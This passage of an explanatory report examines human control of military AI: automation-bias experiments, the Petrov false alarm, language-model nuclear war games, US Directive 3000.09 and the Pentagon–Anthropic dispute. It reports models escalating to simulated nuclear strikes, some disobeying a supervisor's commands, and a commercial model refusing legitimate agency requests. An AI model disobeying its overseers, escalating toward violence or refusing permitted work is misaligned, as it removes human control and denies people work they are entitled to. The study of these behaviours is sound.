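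Participants destroyed more wrong targets when they were busier. In a half-hour session with seven unexpected events, the 12 participants made this error once between them. With 13 events, they made it seven times. Each person nominally had two chances to make the error in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%.

The effect of giving operators only a veto is much less certain. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report that drones destroyed friendly targets more often when operators had only a veto. Cummings and Mitchell interpret these errors as a sign of automation bias. But the differences between the modes were not statistically significant, and operators with the least computer help also destroyed more wrong targets than those with a moderate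 amount. With three people in each mode, one careless participant could have produced the pattern. In earlier drone experiments that Cummings and Mitchell recount, requiring approval worked better than a veto in one study and made no difference in the next.

Extra help from the computer could also make operators perform worse. One version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them, and its users scored worst in the busy session. The forecasts for the next 5 minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display did not show this. Under pressure, operators treated all the forecasts as equally reliable and spent too much time rearranging later attacks.

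### How far volunteers can stand for trained crews

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. The West Point results suggest that ordinary volunteers defer to the machine more often than trained officers would. Still, the cadets were students answering a survey that took about 12 minutes. They were not under fire and had not been awake all night.

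Errors may also be easier to catch in the laboratory because the advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time. An army would be unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen 500 correct recommendations may be less prepared for a wrong one than a student who has heard a robot disagree six times in 12 rounds. However, real crews, unlike the students, can sometimes wait, look again or call someone.

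Training does not entirely remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that cockpit display design contributes to this bias even among highly trained pilots.

People may also be more sceptical of some kinds of advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. These comments are weaker evidence than a count of changed decisions. They may also be poor evidence about target identification, since people can doubt a machine's morals and still trust it to recognise a tank.

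### Remedies and what they cost in time

One common proposal is to have people examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they see the machine's recommendation. Participants in the identification experiments already did this, and they still changed most of the answers that the robot disputed. Answering first may have helped somewhat, but the experiments had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first. The practice takes at least the time of one unaided judgement, which was up to 10 seconds in the aircraft task.

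Holbrook and colleagues suggest, but did not test, requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. A 30-second pause for each of 1,000 targets a day would take 20 reviewers an extra 25 minutes each, which is a modest delay in a bombing campaign. A missile-defence operator with only 13.6 seconds could not pause for that long.

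Training requires months or years before an attack but takes no time during it. The West Point study's results on training are encouraging, but the study did not test its effect because it did not randomly assign people to receive it. CSET recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits.

None of these experiments tested an independent second judgement, but its possible benefit can be calculated. If two reviewers must both approve a target, each misses half of the wrong targets, and their errors are independent, together they miss a quarter. If they read the same outdated file, they may still miss nearly half. Two reviewers working at the same time need twice the staff but little extra time. They also reject more correct targets. If each wrongly rejects 10%, and their errors are again independent, together they reject 19%.

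Explanations from the machine are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the best results from designs that push people to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Heller's defence of the machine

These findings could be an argument for removing the person. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers have biases, physical limits and strong emotions. Danger worsens their judgement, and they too kill the wrong people when they are tired and frightened. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of armed conflict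 better than human soldiers do.

Heller also rejects the claim that a machine decides to kill. In his view, people make that decision when they choose which kinds of person or object it will attack. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which would move the main human check to an earlier stage.

The experiments partly support Heller. Without advice or danger, Holbrook's participants misidentified 28% to 35% of the targets, though the researchers had made the task difficult on purpose. But Heller's conclusion compares soldiers as they are with machines as he expects them to become. Critics make a similar mistake if they compare today's machines with a perfect soldier. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the choice between control and certification, points out that engineers need to know the strengths and limits of both people and technology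 before dividing the work between them, and that these are often unclear.

### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers would need to give the same scenes to people alone, a machine alone, and people working with the machine. In the invented example below, people alone would attack 10% of 500 civilian objects, and the machine alone would attack 5% of the same 500. When they work together, the machine proposes targets and a person must approve each one.

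| Invented case | Civilian objects attacked |
|---|---|
| People alone | 50 |
| Machine alone | 25 |
| Joint, independent errors, reviewers never give way | 2.5 |
| Joint, independent errors, reviewers give way in 60% of disagreements | 16 |
| Joint, the same objects usually fool both, reviewers give way in 60% of disagreements | 23 |

The 60% is close to the rate in Holbrook's experiments. In the last case, reviewers on their own would have misjudged 80% of the objects that fooled the machine. Even reviewers who usually defer to the machine can prevent many wrongful attacks if they make different mistakes from it, but their approval adds almost no protection if they make the same ones. Testing people and machines separately would not show how much their mistakes overlap, so the joint error rate has to be measured by testing them together.

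For the result to apply to war, the participants should be serving crews, some of them short of sleep, using the displays and time limits they would have in combat. The machine should make errors as rarely as it does in the field, including errors that an enemy has deliberately caused. Half of the joint teams should have to approve each attack, and the other half should only be able to veto it. Each group should have many more than three people. Researchers would also need to count the military targets missed under each arrangement, because a reviewer could avoid attacking civilians by rejecting every target.

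## Nuclear launch decisions and language models in crisis war games

Trusting a faulty machine would be most dangerous at the top of the chain of command, where a national leader may have only minutes to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack. In September 1983, a Soviet officer received a false warning of a nuclear attack and had to judge whether it was real.

### Petrov's report

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system. Just after midnight on 26 September, the system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and then four more. Petrov could pass the warning to his superiors or declare it a false alarm, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. If he dismissed a real attack, the missiles might land before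 the Soviet Union struck back. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that he had 10 minutes to decide.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The National Security Archive cites a later finding that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch. Petrov received a reprimand for errors in his logbook, not for reporting a false alarm.

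Petrov's screen showed an attack, as the Patriot crew's had before they fired at the Tornado. But Petrov, unlike the crew, had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and what he saw did not match it.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to report warnings up the chain of command, and experts disagree about what would have happened if he had passed this one on. The online biography *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, who believed that leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, replies that there were at least three more levels of assessment and decision-making above Petrov.

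Podvig's view seems stronger for that night. The radars would still have shown nothing, and Petrov's superiors could also have wondered why the United States would attack with only five missiles. But Soviet leaders feared an American attack in 1983, which would have made the warning easier to believe. A false alarm showing hundreds of missiles would also have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt.

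### The minutes left for a leader

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. A leader who wants to fire back before it lands has much less time than that:

**decision time = flight time − assessment − briefing − sending the order and launching**

The hypothetical cases below assume that staff need 5 minutes to detect and assess an attack and 3 minutes to reach and brief the leader, and that the forces need 10 minutes to receive the order and launch.

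| Invented case | Minutes for the leader |
|---|---|
| Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | 12 |
| The same, with 6 extra minutes to check the warning | 6 |
| The same as the first case, with assessment 3 minutes faster | 15 |
| Missile from a nearby submarine, 12-minute flight | none |

This deadline exists only if the leader insists on launching before the enemy's missiles arrive. A country with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate afterwards, so its leader can wait to see whether the attack is real. The country may lose its land-based missiles if its leader waits, which is why some planners want the option of launching on warning.

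No one can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas a bomber crew can turn back until it releases its weapons. The missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes, and its warheads then coast towards the target on a path largely fixed by their speed and direction. Test missiles carry devices that destroy them if they stray, but armed forces are not known to put such devices on missiles meant for war, because an enemy who learned the code could disable the missiles.

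### The first games with language models

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he added that people already use chatbots to advise strategists. War games are one way to find out what advice the models might give.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three opening situations, with 10 games of each combination, or 150 in all. In each game, one model played all eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack.

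The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave each a score of:

**2ˣ − 4**

De-escalation (level 1) scored −2, and a nuclear attack (level 6) scored 60. The table shows results for the neutral situation, which began without an attack.

| Model | Nuclear share of actions | Average nuclear actions per game | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
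| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.1% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-3.5's rate of 0.21% still amounted to about 12 nuclear actions in 10 games. The average score can also be a misleading guide to nuclear use. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but it scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which sometimes did, because GPT-4 took many milder hostile actions.

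All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a game. Most of the increases in escalation between the first and last days were not significant either. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version lacked the training that makes models safer and better at following instructions.

These models are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

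### How much a prompt can change

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, instructing the model to reason privately about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell to zero across 10 games. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48%.

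Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is useful to people who write prompts for these models, but it is less reassuring about human control. If 50 words in a prompt can make a model much less aggressive, a different 50 might make it more aggressive, and a leader reading the model's advice may never see the prompt. Ten games with one model are also too few to show that nuclear actions would stay at zero.

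### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

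Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the 21 games, strategic nuclear threats in 76%, and full-scale nuclear war in three. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight games and typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents this "deadline effect" as a reason not to judge a model by a single scenario. Real leaders face deadlines too, so a test without one may miss the behaviour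 that matters most. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the deadline.

### How the rules of the game encouraged escalation

The prompts in some of these games came close to instructing the models to launch a nuclear attack. In the first-strike scenario, each model's prompt stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of full-scale nuclear war in this scenario, and it may have been following its prompt.

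The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and a lead of five points ended the game. A concession therefore tended to bring a model closer to defeat. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full-scale nuclear war on the same turn. In a real war, a country could launch its surviving missiles after an attack, so a one-sided nuclear victory would be far less likely.

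An "accident" rule also made the games more likely to escalate. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents could never make an action milder. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. The criticism is fair for claims about which actions the models chose. However, when a model keeps choosing options close to full-scale war, even a small accidental escalation can start one, and real crises have accidents too.

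The 95% figure may also count some games as nuclear use even though nobody fired a nuclear weapon. It includes every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the options above that level are threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat without the nuclear threshold being crossed.

The models also had nothing to lose if a game ended in nuclear war. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a model may reason about nuclear war without fear. People who play war games don't risk their lives either, but they can imagine their own city being attacked.

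### A larger test without a game

No one has directly replicated Payne's tournament. The nearest later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 underlying scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the options for those were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

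Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the combined rate by at most 8 percentage points. With no opponent to beat and no territory to win, the models were much more restrained than in Payne's games. This suggests that the rules of those games explain part of the escalation, although the models and questions also differed.

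The models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers set the temperature to 1, and a lower setting might have made the answers more consistent. But consistency would not make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

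The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also have no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether experts would have chosen these options less often.

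### Models compared with human experts

The most direct comparison of language models with people used a crisis without nuclear options. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts in 48 teams advise the US president during a simulated confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same game, and the researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions.

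GPT-3.5's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 16 actions, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on nine. In the first part of the game, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, a stronger claim than these mixed results support.

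The models were poor substitutes for a group of advisers. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A leader who asked such a model to simulate a debate could therefore get several speakers who don't really disagree.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because their training texts contain far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. States also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

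Their objection is convincing if a planner wants to use the models to predict an enemy's actions. It matters less for finding out what advice a model would give, because that requires testing the model's own behaviour. Such a test, which none of these studies ran, should include the prompts, data and tools that officials would use, and should measure whether the advice changes their decisions.

### What governments have promised

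On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, covering actions critical to "informing" such decisions as well as carrying them out. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, Russia, India and Pakistan had also promised some form of human control, leaving Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states that had not.

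In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of nuclear launches. The defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

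These promises are easy to make because leaders rarely want to give up their most important decision. They are also hard to verify, since no government will let a rival inspect its command system. Governments may also be tempted to break them. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when automation reduces human control over carrying it out, which is the same logic as the "full auto" signal in the RAND war game.

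### AI before the launch decision

A promise that a person will decide whether to launch does little to ensure that a person also does Petrov's job of assessing warnings. In a hypothetical crisis, one program classifies a satellite signal as an attack, another summarises the evidence, and a language model drafts three responses. The president chooses one of them and gives the order. A human makes the launch decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but software determines what the president believes and which options the president is given.

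The president could reject the advice, but would need a reason. Automation bias and a short deadline both make rejecting it harder. If the summary leaves out that the radars show nothing, the president loses the kind of evidence that helped Petrov. The 2022 commitment covers this problem better than the Biden–Xi statement because it mentions the information behind a decision, but it doesn't specify how much a person must check.

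Some safeguards would take little time in a crisis. Officials could receive the raw satellite and radar reports separately, with a note of which sensors disagree. They could also ask a model the same question several times in advance, with different wording, to see whether its advice changes. If it recommended a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, the president would know not to treat that advice as settled.

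### Could better warning give leaders more time?

Faster detection could give leaders more time to think, as Horowitz suggests. In the invented cases above, saving 3 minutes of assessment increased a leader's time from 12 minutes to 15. Better software might also recognise sunlight on clouds, so that false alarms reach fewer people. A few extra minutes could let a leader facing a real attack call an adviser or contact the other government.

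However, the extra time may not remain available for the decision, since staff could use it to prepare more options or a rival could shorten it by moving its missiles closer. As with the target reviews in Iran, extra minutes also help only if they bring new evidence.

Better warning systems can also make people trust an alarm too much. Suppose a system detects every real attack but also produces one false alarm a year, and a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. About 0.1% of its alarms are genuine. If better software cuts false alarms to one every 10 years, the genuine share rises to about 1%, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are still false. People who have gone years without a false alarm may find that hard to believe. A real attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so the genuine share could be much higher then, but nobody knows by how much.

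Better warning is most valuable to a leader whose forces can survive an attack, because that leader can use the extra information and still wait for proof before launching. If the plan depends on launching before the missiles arrive, better warning may only make a false alarm more convincing.

The LessWrong post on Payne's accident rule proposes letting AI veto a nuclear escalation but never start one. This would keep an aggressive model from causing a launch. It would also give software power over a head of government, and an enemy who found a way to trigger the veto could prevent retaliation. A weaker version, in which the software could list reasons to doubt a warning and people could overrule it, seems more practical. Petrov's superiors would have found such a list useful if he had passed the warning on.

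## The US directive on autonomous weapons and control before launch

Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches don't settle how much people must decide about other weapons. The main US policy on this is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive relies heavily on decisions people make before launch, from a weapon's initial design to the order to use it.

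The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Scharre (2023) calls this the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically and considered it inadequate.

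### What "appropriate" allows

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and the directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can assess an area, decide to launch, and leave the weapon to select and attack targets there.

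The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A fire-and-forget missile also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people intend to use a weapon, whereas the chair of the UN experts read their 2026 definition as a test of what a weapon can do.

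### Two reviews and the exceptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans, and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they consider whether the tests and training have shown that people can use the weapon as intended.

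Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against enemy equipment, and weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The exemption for defensive weapons depends on the intended target, so it covers the job Patriot was doing in 2003, even though Patriot mistakenly shot down a Tornado. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

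The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public learns much less, and when DefenseScoop asked about the process, the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

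### Testing and the duty to stop

Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would include the box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment. The directive calls on developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it sets no maximum error rate and leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

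Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and changes made after the main tests require further testing. These two requirements can conflict in wartime, when testing may delay a correction by weeks.

The directive also requires that, after launch, a weapon complete its attack within a time, area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A weapon without a working radio link can only end the attack. These limits may not prevent an attack on the wrong vehicle, since the weapon could make that mistake within its permitted time and area.

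### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to report and explain any change to the directive to Congress within 30 days.

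The memorandum could lead the revision to either loosen or tighten limits on autonomous weapons. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that flies without a communications link, so the requirement, read strictly, would restrict such weapons more than the 2023 directive does.

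In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision of the directive shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a considerable gap, because the directive covers only weapons and so presumably leaves out decision-support systems like the one US forces used in Iran.

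### The Senate's provisions and a new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Weapons would have to allow operator supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

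The draft's requirement for supervision could be much stricter than the directive's. The drones reportedly tested near Bakhmut, which had no connection to their operators, probably could not have met it, though much would depend on the final wording and on whether an onboard timer counts as a way to end an attack. The draft nevertheless urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It also gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

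On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress does not act.

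The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. It may also receive purchasing powers that normally belong to the armed services. The directive currently makes the services responsible for designing and testing weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them within their approved limits. A single headquarters that did both could pass lessons from combat to engineers faster, but it would also have a reason to accept its own weapons too easily, which would make the senior reviews more important as an outside check.

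### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The company that supplies an AI model may also want to limit its use in weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

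According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued during the negotiations that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

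Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

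Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. He then did so under two different laws. Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

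On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and was concerned that overly constrained AI models might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

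Neither ruling settles whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use one that way. The worry about unexpected refusals has some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the agency was not using the version made for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The restriction on autonomous warfare, by contrast, existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

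The directive requires weapons to stop in some circumstances, so the dispute is partly about who may set the limits. A supplier may know best how its model fails. But elected governments normally decide which lawful weapons their forces use, and a general may not want to depend on a company's view of what is safe. The June memorandum favors the government. It requires that no company be able to disable or block an AI system that US forces depend on, and it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes in its summary that many people see the clause on contracts as a response to this dispute.

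### One weapon from design to launch

The directive assumes that people at several stages can together exercise enough judgement over a weapon before it is launched. A hypothetical drone illustrates what each of these people can know. The drone has no radio link. It searches an area for up to 30 minutes for trucks that carry rocket launchers and attacks the first vehicle that its software classifies as a launcher.

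The designers know what the drone should attack, what its camera can see and what it does when its time runs out, but not where someone will use it, perhaps years later.

The testers show the drone 3,000 civilian trucks, and it attacks none of them. By the 3/*n* rule, they can be fairly confident that its error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, for trucks and weather like those in the tests. The officials who review the weapon see this figure, but they can't know how many trucks will be on a particular road on a particular day.

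The mission planners do know the road and expect 20 civilian trucks in 30 minutes, which puts the risk of attacking one at no more than about 2%. If they cut the search to 10 minutes, the drone would see about seven trucks and the risk would fall to 0.7%, but it would be more likely to miss the launcher.

The commander has an hour-old image of the area and can weigh the risk against the harm the launcher might do. The decision to launch is the last one a human makes, and nobody learns anything new until the drone has attacked or run out of time.

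Two things could then go wrong. The police might close a nearby motorway and send 200 trucks down this road. Or it might be planting season, with half of the 20 trucks carrying irrigation pipes, which the software mistakes for launch tubes one time in five.

| Civilian trucks the drone sees | Chance that it attacks one |
|---|---|
| 7, in a 10-minute search | 0.7% |
| 20, in a 30-minute search | 2% |
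| 200, after the motorway closes | 18% |
| 20, of which 10 carry pipes | 89% |

The table assumes that the drone has an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary trucks and sees them all before it finds a launcher. In the last two cases, everyone may have followed the directive and the drone would still be within its time and area limits, so the requirement that it stop outside them would probably not help.

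The motorway closure was hard to foresee, but someone could have caught the problem with the pipes. The testers knew which kinds of truck they had used, and the planners could have found out what farmers in the area carry in spring, but neither group had both pieces of information. If the testers passed on a list of untested vehicles and conditions with the weapon, the planners would have a reason to check whether any of them were likely in the area.

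### Deciding in advance

People usually make better decisions when they have time to think and colleagues who can disagree with them. Before launch, a commander can spend hours or days consulting lawyers and intelligence staff instead of deciding in seconds. A person who approves a specific target can also be mistaken, as the cases of the Tornado and the school in Minab showed.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher who works on military technology, develops this idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Some operations are too fast for people to follow, or too slow for anyone to stay attentive throughout. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would authorise a system's actions in advance, for stated circumstances, and take responsibility for them.

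Under such a directive, the commander in the invented mission might instruct the drone to abandon the search if it counts more than 40 vehicles, which would very probably prevent an attack after the motorway closes. Investigators could also read what the commander had authorised, which would make responsibility clearer.

The limit of 40 vehicles would not help with the pipes, since only 20 trucks are on the road. An instruction written in advance works only if someone anticipated the circumstance and the weapon's sensors can recognise it. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a commander's directive puts other people at risk, while a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body. Doctors applying a patient's directive can see how the patient is doing, but no person is there to interpret the commander's directive when something unexpected happens.

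### What a later look can add

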